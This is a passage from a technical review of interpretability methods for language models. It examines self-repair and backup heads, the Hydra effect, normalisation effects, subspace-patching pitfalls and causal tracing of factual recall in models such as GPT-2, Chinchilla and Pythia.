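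*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It ablates whole groups of heads on 128 pairs of names and ranks the interaction between the Name Movers and the Negative Name Movers first. Mean-ablating the two Negative Name Movers alone shifts the logit difference by 2.27, while mean-ablating them together with the Name Movers shifts it by only 0.14.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that ablation does not activate backup components. They vary an upstream signal gradually, from its normal strength through zero to its value on the opposite prompt, and measure the total effect of later components at each step. If a component switched on only after the signal was lost, its effect would stay flat and then rise. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention can reach instead follow a straight line, and all seven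 lines slope against the signal. On this reading, the heads are counterweights that already oppose the signal in the intact model, and ablation removes what they were opposing.

L10H7 fits this account well, and so does L11H2, which is harmful until the Name Movers are removed. The evidence that the response is exactly linear is weaker. Ahmad and colleagues checked four larger models at intermediate strengths that the fit had not used, but they concede that this confirms a smooth response without excluding other smooth curves. Their point about method holds even if the response is not linear. A single ablation gives only one point on the curve, so it cannot distinguish a backup component that switches on from an opposing component that stops opposing, whether the researcher splices or recomputes.

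### Removing many heads at once

Single-head scores also fail to predict the effect of replacing several heads together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced all 26 circuit heads with their values from the three-name sentence, at every position, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Replacing all the heads caused the smaller drop in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

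Both sentences end in the same word at the same position, so the 144 heads together are a complete cut for the last position. The smaller number, 3.68, is therefore the gap between the two prompts' logit differences. The three-name sentence gives the model no reason to prefer "Mary" or "John", so its logit difference should average near zero. A fall of 4.75 exceeds the gap and leaves the model preferring "John" by about 1.1.

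The other 118 heads produce the overshoot. Replacing them while the circuit is intact lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help the model predict the right name. But once the circuit has been replaced, replacing them as well raises the difference by 1.08, so by then they were shifting it towards the wrong name.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general formula for such cases. The joint effect of patching two groups is the sum of their separate effects plus a cross-interaction, which is how much one group's effect changes when the other is already patched. Here the cross-interaction is −2.52, and 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 matches the joint effect of 3.68 up to rounding. With more than two groups, there is an interaction term for every pair, every triple and so on, and measuring one group at a time captures none of them.

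For a pair of heads, the sign of this term reflects how they are connected. All 36 cross-interactions between the S-Inhibition heads and the Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads are negative. Each head matters less once the other is removed, as one would expect of heads that act in sequence. The eight cross-interactions between the S-Inhibition heads and the Negative Name Movers are all positive. Patching L8H6 reduces the harm done by L10H7 from 1.25 to 0.62 and the harm done by L11H10 from 0.83 to 0.41, probably because the model then predicts "Mary" less strongly, which leaves less to suppress.

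MLPs show similar behaviour on another task. Given a sentence of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small tends to predict endings above 32. Replacing the output of layer 1's MLP with its average over prompts whose first year ends in 01 lowers the model's score by 0.374, and doing the same to layer 2's MLP lowers it by 0.517. Replacing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so each partly compensates for the loss of the other. Wang and colleagues' path patching would not isolate this kind of compensation. It freezes heads but recomputes MLPs, so it counts any compensation by a later MLP as part of the patched head's direct effect.

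## Later layers that compensate for an ablated one

McGrath and colleagues found compensation like that among GPT-2 small's Name Movers in a larger model, and on factual recall rather than a grammatical task. They called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, though they concede that the comparison is imperfect because the compensation is, on average, incomplete.

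### Factual recall in Chinchilla 7B

The model is a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The prompts come from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements originally meant for testing methods that edit a model's knowledge. Each of the 1,209 prompts joins a subject to a relation and stops before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the right continuation is "baseball".

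McGrath and colleagues treated each attention layer (all its heads together) and each MLP as one component, and looked only at the last token position. They measured both effects on the logit of the token the intact model ranks first, minus the mean logit over the vocabulary. For the direct effect, they used direct logit attribution with a fixed denominator. For the total effect, they used resample ablation, replacing the layer's output with its output on another Counterfact prompt and recomputing everything after it. A single replacement gives a noisy result, so they used 15 different prompts as sources.

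One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. Ablating a layer takes away what it adds to the logit, and it also deprives later layers of an input they may need. In most layers and on most prompts the researchers found the opposite. The two measures also correlated poorly in all but the late layers, where few components remain that could respond. (They plot the correlation layer by layer and give no overall figure.)

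To find the cause, they measured the direct effect of every later layer in both the intact run and the ablated run. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLPs had been lowering the answer's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

The researchers then ablated every layer on every prompt and added up the changes in the later layers' direct effects. For ablations in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so ablating a layer with a direct effect of 2 would lower the logit by only about 0.6. The 70 per cent figure combines attention layers and MLPs, and the researchers give no separate figure for attention. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the direct effect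 explained 92 per cent of the variance in the compensation, but at every layer past the 13th it made up for only part of the loss.

DeepMind trained this model without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected of causing the backup heads in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues say they have disproved that guess, but they have shown only that later layers can compensate without dropout. Dropout may still contribute in models trained with it. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks a component by accident, which would reward a network for tolerating the loss, but they didn't test this.

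### More support or less suppression

The total effect shrinks if, after the ablation, a later attention layer contributes more or a later MLP suppresses the answer less, and these two responses can produce exactly the same pair of measurements. In the table, an early component adds 1 to the answer's logit, and a later component responds when a researcher sets that contribution to zero.

| Mechanism | Later component, base run | Later component, after ablation | Output, base run | Output, after ablation |
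|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another component takes over | 0 | +0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Suppression ends | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

In both rows the direct effect is −1, the total effect is −0.3, and the later component's contribution rises by 0.7. Before the ablation, the later component contributed nothing in the upper row, and the early component supplied the entire output. In the lower row, the later component was already cancelling most of the early component's contribution of 1, so the output was well below 1 even before the ablation.

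McGrath and colleagues, who call the suppression "erasure", found that the mix of the two mechanisms changes with depth. When they ablated earlier layers, changes in later attention made up a considerably larger part of the response. By layer 22 the MLPs' response was the better predictor. Compensation was most regular at layer 23, where nearly all of it came from MLPs suppressing less rather than from other attention layers taking over.

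The measurements also don't show how much of layer 18's role layer 20 takes over when layer 18 is ablated. Layer 20 may restore only the logit, or it may also supply information that later layers would have taken from layer 18. The researchers note that distinguishing these possibilities would require experiments with several ablations at once.

### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla 70B

Lieberum and colleagues compared direct and total effects in the 70-billion-parameter model of the same family, on six topics from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They used direct effect to select the 45 heads and MLPs described earlier, and measured total effect only for those.

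Head 62 of layer 40 (L40H62) has the largest direct effect of any component. It attends from the last position to the letter of the right answer and raises that letter's logit. Head 18 of layer 24 has a total effect far larger than its direct effect. It attends to the text of the right answer, and its output helps heads like L40H62 find the matching letter. Using path patching with the attention of heads like L40H62 as the receiver, the researchers found several other heads that influence this search.

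The two components at the top of the direct ranking had total effects clearly smaller than their attributions, and the shortfall is probably larger than it looks because of how the total effect is measured. The patch comes from a question with a different right letter, and the researchers record how much that letter gains relative to the mean of A, B, C and D. Suppose a head raises the right letter by 1.6 and leaves the others alone. Relative to the mean, it adds 1.2 to the right letter and takes 0.4 from each wrong one, so its attribution is 1.2. The patch, however, moves the head's contribution to the new letter from −0.4 to +1.2, a gain of 1.6. If later components did not respond, total effects should therefore exceed attributions by about a third.

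Lieberum and colleagues were denoising, so their patch also inserts a signal for a letter that the rest of the run does not support. Later layers may be damping this signal without replacing anything, so the result is not necessarily a Hydra effect. The researchers list mixing activations from two prompts among the possible causes.

The researchers considered dropping components with a low total effect from their list, to exclude heads whose contribution later layers always cancel. They kept all 45 components because the total effect depended on the prompt. Head 26 of layer 30 had a median total effect of zero but a sizeable one on some prompts, and almost all 45 components had a negative total effect whenever B was the right answer, which the researchers could not explain. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance.

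### Single heads on ordinary text

Both Chinchilla studies used narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time on general text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). Their models include GPT-2 small and medium, three sizes of Pythia (a family of open research models) and Llama-7B. For the GPT-2 and Pythia models, they used a million tokens of The Pile, Pythia's training dataset.

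They define self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Most heads contribute little on most tokens, so the researchers focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where a given head's direct effect was largest. On those tokens, ablating many of the later-layer heads in every model led to self-repair, which on average made up for only part of the lost contribution.

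Repair varies widely from token to token. In Pythia-410M, the researchers plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads. Two of the heads appeared to be repaired on average, but the repair on individual tokens ranged from almost nothing to more than the original direct effect, in which case the prediction improved after the ablation. The other two heads showed no clear relation between direct effect and change in logit. One of them, head 14 of layer 20, had substantial direct effects, which suggests that the model repairs its loss almost fully. McGrath and colleagues had seen similar scatter when ablating whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda had suspected that the size of those ablations caused it, but the results for single heads were just as noisy.

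### Repair by the final normalisation

Some of the repaired heads in Pythia were in the last layer. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP of a layer take the same input, so only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow a last-layer head. With no later head or MLP to compensate, the repair had to come from the normalisation.

The normalisation's denominator is proportional to the length of the stream vector, so when an ablation shortens the stream, everything still in it counts for more. With S for this scale before the ablation and S′ for the scale after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

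change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

For example, suppose the stream has length 10, the correct token has a logit of 10, and the head has a direct effect of 0.5. Suppose also that the head's output has length 1, with a component of 0.25 along the stream. Setting that output to zero leaves a stream of length √(100 − 2 × 10 × 0.25 + 1) = √96, or about 9.80, so S/S′ is about 1.02. Multiplying by this ratio raises the old logit by 0.21 and the lost contribution from 0.50 to 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.30 instead of 0.50. The change in scale offsets two fifths of the direct effect, although no later head or MLP has changed its output.

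A replacement from another prompt has a weaker effect of this kind because it restores some length. Suppose it also has length 1, is at right angles to the rest of the stream and adds nothing to the correct token's logit. The stream's new length is then √97, about 9.85, and the logit falls by 0.35.

Rushing and Nanda measured S/S′ for a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on all of those tokens when they set the head's output to zero, on 98.75 per cent when they replaced it with its average, and on 90.66 per cent when they resampled it. They suggest that where a head strongly supports the right token, other components tend to support it too, so the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream and removing it makes the summed vector shorter.

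Across models and on the same kind of selected tokens, the normalisation restored about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect in many layers. The researchers rightly call this figure directional, because the shares were too extreme to average until they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100 per cent. In their discussion they also describe the 30 per cent as a share of the *repair*, but their calculation supports describing it as a share of the direct effect. The two differ because if a model repairs 60 per cent of a direct effect, then 30 per cent of the direct effect is half of the repair.

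This result qualifies the earlier observation by Lieberum and colleagues that patching one component barely changes the normalisation denominator. Even a 2 per cent change rescales the whole logit, and the direct effect under study may be only a twentieth of that logit. On the indirect-object task, however, the mean logit difference is 3.56, so the same 2 per cent would restore only 0.07. Normalisation can therefore account for a large part of the repair in one study and a small part in another simply because one reports a logit and the other a difference between two logits.

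### Repair by a few neurons

Rushing and Nanda also looked inside the MLPs that suppress less after an ablation. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, so each neuron has its own direct effect. In Pythia-160M they resampled head 11 of layer 10, just before the last MLP. They then took the 2 per cent of tokens on which that MLP repaired most and, for each token, found the neuron that contributed most to the repair. That neuron usually had a negative direct effect in the intact run and a less negative one after the ablation. The MLP as a whole nearly always supported the right token, so measuring only the layer's direct effect would have missed these suppressing neurons.

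The repair can be concentrated in very few neurons. When the researchers ablated head 8 of layer 30 in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP, made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of cases. But the neurons that compensate vary from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 per cent of the tokens.

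The paper gives no overall share of repair for these neurons, because small changes in the set-up could have changed the result. It estimates that about 40 per cent of the last layer's neurons change a little after an ablation, some up and some down, and that these changes largely cancel. The few most helpful neurons can therefore add up to more than the layer's whole repair, which also makes a share hard to give.

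All the models in these two studies and in the Chinchilla work date from 2019 to 2023, so the percentages describe that generation.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Rushing and Nanda caution that what looks like repair may be erratic behaviour with no role in normal operation. An ablation can put a model into an internal state that no input would produce and that training never prepared it for. They had first assumed that models repair themselves purposefully, but the normalisation result made them doubt this, because the repair there is a by-product of dividing by a vector's length.

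Subspace patching, in which a researcher replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction, can mislead for this reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a patch can change the output as desired through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

Their toy network has three hidden units and copies its input x to the output. The units take the values x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because its value is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output. If the base run has input 1 and the source run has input 5, patching along the direction that weights the first two units equally raises both by 2, because their average is 0.5 in the base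 run and 2.5 in the source run. The units become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patched direction appears to carry the input to the output, although neither of its units normally does.

The researchers found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it produces a desired output. The direction was meant to encode whether the indirect object is the first or second name in the sentence, and a successful patch would make the model prefer the other name. They trained one direction in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then repeated each patch without the part of the direction that later computation cannot read.

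| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, readable part of the direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, readable part of the direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its unreadable part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the original answer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers also used 40 pairs of facts to train directions that would make the model give one fact's answer to another fact's prompt. Patching along these directions often succeeded in MLPs where replacing the whole activation did almost nothing. As a control, they replaced an MLP's weights with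 random matrices, and training still found a direction with a strong effect.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) responds to an earlier version of the paper, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023). Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop distributed alignment search, is an author of both the reply and the later version of the paper it criticises. Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion", regard the effects as facts about how networks represent things, and find the evidence weak. They consider the search that found one direction a failure, because the direction reverses only 4.2 per cent of answers in a model that solves the task more than 90 per cent of the time. They also argue that a direction trained and tested on the same pair of facts could hardly fail to produce the right answer.

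Those are strong objections to the experiments, particularly the one on facts. Their argument from the toy network is less convincing. They apply the readable-part check to the third unit, which does carry the input, and find that the patch keeps only 20 per cent of its effect, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5. So, they argue, the check would reject a correct explanation. But this figure depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch by a direction of length 1, and rescaling the readable part to that length gives the full output of 5. The misleading direction then passes as well, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction and both readable parts lie along it. The toy network therefore can't be used to judge whether the check works, though it can show how the problem arises.

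Makelov and colleagues expect this geometry to be common, arising wherever an unused MLP sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and Wu and colleagues agree. For compensation, the most useful result is the contrast in the table. The misleading effect came from a direction chosen by optimisation, and it disappeared when the researchers replaced the entire activation with its value from another prompt. The ablations that reveal self-repair also replace entire outputs and don't search for a direction.

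### How natural a natural replacement is

McGrath and colleagues chose resampling to avoid unnatural values. If a model is trained without dropout of whole layers, no layer's output is zero during training, and an average over many prompts may not match the output on any of them. A resampled output comes from a real prompt. Using resampled outputs, McGrath and colleagues found 70 per cent compensation, and Rushing and Nanda found repair in all their models. These results rule out the simplest version of the objection, that compensation is a response to zeros.

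Patching a natural part into an activation can still make the whole activation unnatural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* for patches that exchange some of an activation's entries. Suppose a model's natural activations have two entries and fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 from the centre and so outside the disc. The proof extends to nearly every shape; the exception is boxes aligned with the axes, where any combination of permitted entries is also permitted. The same reasoning applies to a residual stream in which one layer's output comes from a sentence about baseball and the rest from a sentence about Paris.

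Grant and colleagues also compared natural and altered activations for three common methods: adding an average difference between two conditions, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of distributed alignment search. All three produced altered activations that were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid. A deviation is harmless to a claim about the output if adding it leaves the output unchanged for every activation under consideration. They call the set of such deviations the behavioural null space. Deviations that open hidden pathways are harmful, and Grant and colleagues construct synthetic networks in which this happens while the behaviour still seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. As a partial remedy, they add a training penalty that keeps altered activations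 close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the deviation without loss of accuracy.

They add that a deviation can be harmless to a claim about the final output but harmful to a claim about a layer in between, because the layer may change even when the output doesn't. Self-repair fits that description closely. After an ablation that the model repairs well, a researcher can trust that the output barely changed and still doubt whether the later layers are behaving as they do on real inputs.

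This doubt applies more strongly to layers that contribute more after an ablation than to suppressing neurons. Suppressing neurons have negative direct effects in the intact run, so the suppression at least is part of normal operation. The ablation is needed only to show that the suppression depends on the ablated head, since some earlier component might be driving both. A later layer's extra contribution, however, exists only in the altered run. There is still some evidence from unaltered inputs, since Rushing and Nanda report that Backup Name Movers also copy names on ordinary text.

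They see this as support for the iterative inference hypothesis, that many layers each improve on a running guess at the next token. If an early head leaves a task undone, a later head capable of it can still do it. They also found heads that respond to their own output. When they added the output of head 1 of layer 21 in GPT-2 medium to that head's input, its direct effect fell, and it fell further the more they added. On this view, compensation results from how the layers normally work, rather than from a special mechanism or by accident. But the hypothesis can't be general, since the researchers' impression is that later layers don't compensate for ablated induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token.

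### A low total effect beside a high direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0.3, ignoring signs, later layers may have compensated for its ablation. But the gap could also arise because the 1 is an attribution, which leaves out what the replacement adds to the logit, rather than a change in direct effect. An average over prompts can also mislead, as with the Chinchilla head whose median total effect was zero.

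If the gap remains after these checks, the low total effect shows that the model can nearly reach its usual output without this head's usual value, on these prompts and with this replacement. The direct effect shows that the head still added 1 to the logit in the base run. Whether the model would have been much worse off without that 1 depends on which row of the earlier table applies. The head's total and direct effects can't settle this, but the later components' direct effects in the base run can. If those were near zero and rose after the ablation, the head was supplying the answer and the later components replaced its contribution. If they were negative and moved towards zero, the later components were already cancelling most of the head's contribution, and the total effect is the fairer measure of the difference the head made.

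A low total effect is also a poor reason to leave a head out of a circuit. McGrath and colleagues warn about automated searches that rank components by total effect, because total effect doesn't fully reflect the intact network and later layers may compensate more for the more important components. Rushing and Nanda are less worried because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Even a large proportional reduction in such a component's measured effect leaves it near the top of the ranking, so the errors should fall mainly on borderline cases. This argument fails when later layers compensate fully or overcompensate, as they did for L9H6 in GPT-2 small.

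Partial freezing can show where the gap comes from. A researcher repeats the recomputed ablation with the final denominator held at its base value, and any part of the gap that closes was due to normalisation. For a last-layer head in Pythia, the gap must close completely. The researcher can also hold a suspected layer at its base-run output, as Gong and colleagues did with backup heads, to measure how much of the remaining gap comes from that layer's response. This doesn't remove the worry about unnatural states, because a run with both a foreign value and a frozen layer is even further from the model's normal operation.

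## Early MLP layers in factual recall and persona prompts

Most of the components discussed so far write at the last token position, where a splice into the output can measure them. On a factual prompt, a model does much of its computation at earlier positions. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", it can look up the landmark's city as soon as it has read "Needle". Freezing all later components gives a measured effect of zero at these positions, so some researchers have frozen only one class of later components and let the others respond.

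### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied where GPT-2 XL recalls such facts. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and the researchers used 1,000 prompts about facts that it knows. They call their procedure causal tracing:

1. Run the prompt normally and store every hidden state, meaning the residual stream at one position after one layer.
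2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings.
3. Repeat the noised run, but set one hidden state to its value from the normal run and recompute everything after it.
4. Record how far the probability of the right answer rises above its value in the noised run.

This is denoising with recomputing, so it measures the total effect of the restored state, which Meng and colleagues call the indirect effect of the noise.

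The noise lowers the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring a late state at the last position recovers much of that loss, which is unsurprising because the output depends on that position. The researchers also found an "early site" in the middle layers at the subject's last token, such as "Needle". Restoring the state after layer 15 there recovers 8.7 of the roughly 18.6 lost percentage points. The appendix gives an average probability of 15.0 per cent after what seems to be the same restoration, a gain of only 6.5 points. The best layer varies between facts, and choosing it for each fact raises the average probability to 19.5 per cent.

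### Restoring a state while the later MLPs stay corrupted

Later positions can read the restored state unchanged, or after MLPs in higher layers have added to the residual stream at the same position. To separate these routes, Meng and colleagues stored the MLP outputs at the subject token during the noised run. They then restored a hidden state as before, but replaced the output of every higher MLP at that token with its stored value. Attention layers at every position and MLPs at other tokens could still respond to the change. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) calls this severed causal tracing.

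Meng and colleagues plot the effect of restoring a state at each layer, with and without the later MLPs frozen. In the lowest layers, restoring a state has an effect only if the MLPs above it can respond. In the higher layers, the effect is nearly the same either way. They place the transition at about layer 18, and find no such transition when they freeze the later attention modules instead.

The researchers infer that the early states act through the MLPs above them. A state in an early layer identifies the subject, but it helps the model answer only after the middle MLPs have processed it. A state in a later layer already contains what those MLPs added, so holding the remaining ones at their corrupted values does little harm.

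Other models show a similar pattern at different depths. In GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) finds a large gap between the effects with and without frozen MLPs, and the gap shrinks after layer 8. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares freezing the MLPs with freezing the attention modules in Gemma-2-2B and finds the largest gap in layers 3 to 10.

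The two curves have to meet by the last layer, because a state after that layer has no MLPs above it and the freeze cannot change its effect. The finding is how early they meet, after fewer than half of the layers in GPT-2 XL and fewer than a third in GPT-J.

Each frozen MLP still adds the output it computed for a garbled subject, so a state restored at layer 2 has about 45 such outputs added to it. The effect of restoring the state may disappear because the right information is missing, because the wrong information outweighs the restored state, or both.

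### Why freezing attention is a weaker test

Frozen attention modules also add corrupted outputs and do much less damage, but this doesn't settle the objection, because freezing probably changes an attention module's output less than an MLP's. An MLP reads only its own position, so after the restoration its input is mostly clean, and freezing it changes its output a lot. An attention head at "Needle" also reads "The" and "Space", which are still noised, so its output would stay partly corrupted even if it weren't frozen.

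This may explain why two tests disagreed in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025), which repeated causal tracing on 100 facts per model. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring the outputs of early MLPs had a large effect, and severing those MLPs removed much of it. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model distilled into the same architecture, restoring the outputs of early attention layers had a large effect, concentrated in the fourth layer, but severing attention there made little difference.

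Choe and colleagues conclude that severing fails to suppress attention's influence. They then used a knockout, which sets a module's output at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. After the knockout, they counted how many of the model's 50 highest-ranked tokens fit the subject. By this measure, early attention contributes more than the MLPs in the Qwen-based models.

The two earlier results don't have to conflict, though. Restoring an attention output inserts what the head gathered from clean subject tokens. Severing tests whether attention has to respond to one restored state while the other subject tokens are still noised. If early attention mainly collects information from the other words of the name, the first test will show a large effect and the second a small one. Single-token subjects would be a good check, because they have no other tokens to noise.

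Meng and colleagues also noticed that attention in the first layers at the last subject token matters more in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2. They suggest that attention may store more of the facts in those models, or that models with fewer layers may have to gather the words of a name in one or two steps.

### Whether the fact is stored there

A frozen-MLP experiment shows that recall depends on the MLPs' response, but it doesn't show what that response contains. Suppose that in one model, the middle MLPs add "Seattle" to the residual stream at "Needle", and a later head copies it to the last position. In another, the MLPs only combine the three tokens into a representation of the Space Needle, and a later head's weights map that representation to Seattle. Freezing the MLPs would remove the effect of an early state in both models, although only the first stores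 the fact in its MLPs.

The freeze also covers all the later MLPs at once, so it can't show whether one of them accounts for most of the effect. The researchers chose only layer 18 for their edits of GPT-2 XL, while the later work on GPT-J used the same kind of test to choose layers 3 through 8.

Individual prompts can also differ from the averages. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi", and the state at "Electric" has little effect or even a negative one. For Madame de Montesson's place of death, the decisive token is "Madame". In another of the researchers' examples, no token of the subject's name has a dominant state.

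Meng and colleagues use editing as well as tracing to test their hypothesis that middle MLPs store facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the output matrix of one MLP so that the subject's vector produces a new output, while disturbing other inputs as little as possible. They tested it in GPT-2 XL on 7,500 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie's area of work was medicine. After the edit, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when the prompt was rephrased. For related subjects that should not have changed, it preferred the true answer to the false one 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. Edits generalised best when made in the middle layers at the last subject token, as tracing had suggested.

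That is good evidence that later layers use what a middle MLP writes at this position, but weaker evidence about where the original fact was stored. The researchers conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 doesn't show that the old fact was stored there. They also optimise the new output vector until the model gives the desired answer. Like the trained directions in GPT-2 small's MLPs, such a vector can work in a place that the model did not previously use for that purpose.

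### Restoring several layers at once

The early site is clear for hidden states, which contain everything that earlier layers have added. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer usually had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten consecutive outputs at once. At the last subject token, the best window of MLPs, centred on layer 17, recovered 6.6 percentage points, while the best window of attention layers recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last position of the prompt, where a window of attention layers centred on layer 32 raised the average probability to 16.5 per cent.

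Window patching combines splicing and recomputing. The window around layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22. If the researchers restored only the MLP in layer 13, the MLPs in layers 14 to 22 would compute new outputs from a stream that is still mostly corrupted. With the window, these MLPs output stored values from the clean run, so they can't affect one another's outputs. The model recomputes everything above layer 22.

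The stored values also contain more information than the window's own layers could reconstruct. In the clean run, the MLP in layer 22 received a residual stream that included contributions from all the layers below it, including the first twelve, computed with the subject intact. Its restored output carries some of that information into the patched run, where those layers are still corrupted. A large window effect is therefore a joint result of several layers and can't be attributed to the centre layer alone.

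Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much patching MLP layers together adds to the effect of patching them separately. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, they patched the MLPs at the last subject token, both in windows of several layers and one layer at a time. They then summed the single-layer effects within each window and compared the peak of these sums with the peak from window patching in the middle layers.

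| Layers in the window | Peak of the joint effect, relative to the peak of the sums |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

The single-layer effects peaked only weakly, at layer 15. Zhang and Nanda suggest that patching a window of layers may block corrupted information that would otherwise flow between them, or that several layers may together do something none can do alone. They recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if those effects are small.

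Measuring effects in probability can produce part of the excess. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and that two MLPs each add enough to its logit to double the odds. Patching either one gives odds of 2 to 9, or 18.2 per cent, a gain of 8.2 points. Patching both gives 4 to 9, or 30.8 per cent, a gain of 20.8 points. The joint effect is 1.27 times the sum of the separate effects, even though neither MLP affects the other and their effects on the logit add. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20 per cent across their combinations of window size, corruption and measure, and one of their measures was the logit difference.

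The height of the peak depends even more on how the researcher corrupts the subject. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts of equal length, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", and used one as the corrupted version of the other. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects. With swapped subjects, the peak hardly stood out. Meng and colleagues had tried several kinds of noise and found similar traces, but they didn't swap subjects.

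Even the prominence of the last subject token depends on the metric. With noise corruption and windows of five MLPs, the summed effects at that token are 1.74 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda found sharper peaks with swapped numbers than with noise on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, though they don't call the results with noise illusory. They suspect that noise puts a model into states that don't occur in training. Their evidence comes from the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where restoring the S-Inhibition heads brings back the full logit difference after a swap of names but only about half of it after noise. Since the original frozen-MLP experiment also used noise, its gap might be smaller with swapped subjects.

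### Persona prompts and the direct effect

Poonia and Jain found a large role for early MLPs in a different setting. When they measured direct effects, they froze everything downstream. They gave three small instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B) a system prompt such as "You are a good student", followed by a multiple-choice question from MMLU. They compared 16 one-word descriptions, four each for race or nationality, colour, positive traits and negative traits, with "a helpful assistant".

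The persona rarely changes the answer. On average, negative descriptions lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.0027 compared with positive ones. For patching, the researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly with one persona and wrongly with the other. In Llama 1B, this left 71 to 300 of about 14,000 questions for each of ten persona pairs. A similar number changed in the opposite direction, so many of these questions are probably near-ties, where a slight disturbance could change the answer in either direction.

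Poonia and Jain patched activations from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one. When they recomputed the later layers after each patch, the MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and the attention in layers 9 to 11 of Llama 1B had consistently high total effects. When they instead spliced in each MLP's new output just before the final normalisation, only MLPs near the end of the network had a direct effect. They conclude that the early MLPs act entirely through later layers.

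That conclusion is right, but the architecture nearly guarantees it. In the first MLP layer, patching only the position of the persona word had almost the same effect as patching every position. That word is far from the end of the prompt, so patching it there has zero direct effect by construction. The splice measures only what the first MLP adds at the last position, and only one attention layer could have moved information about the persona there by that point.

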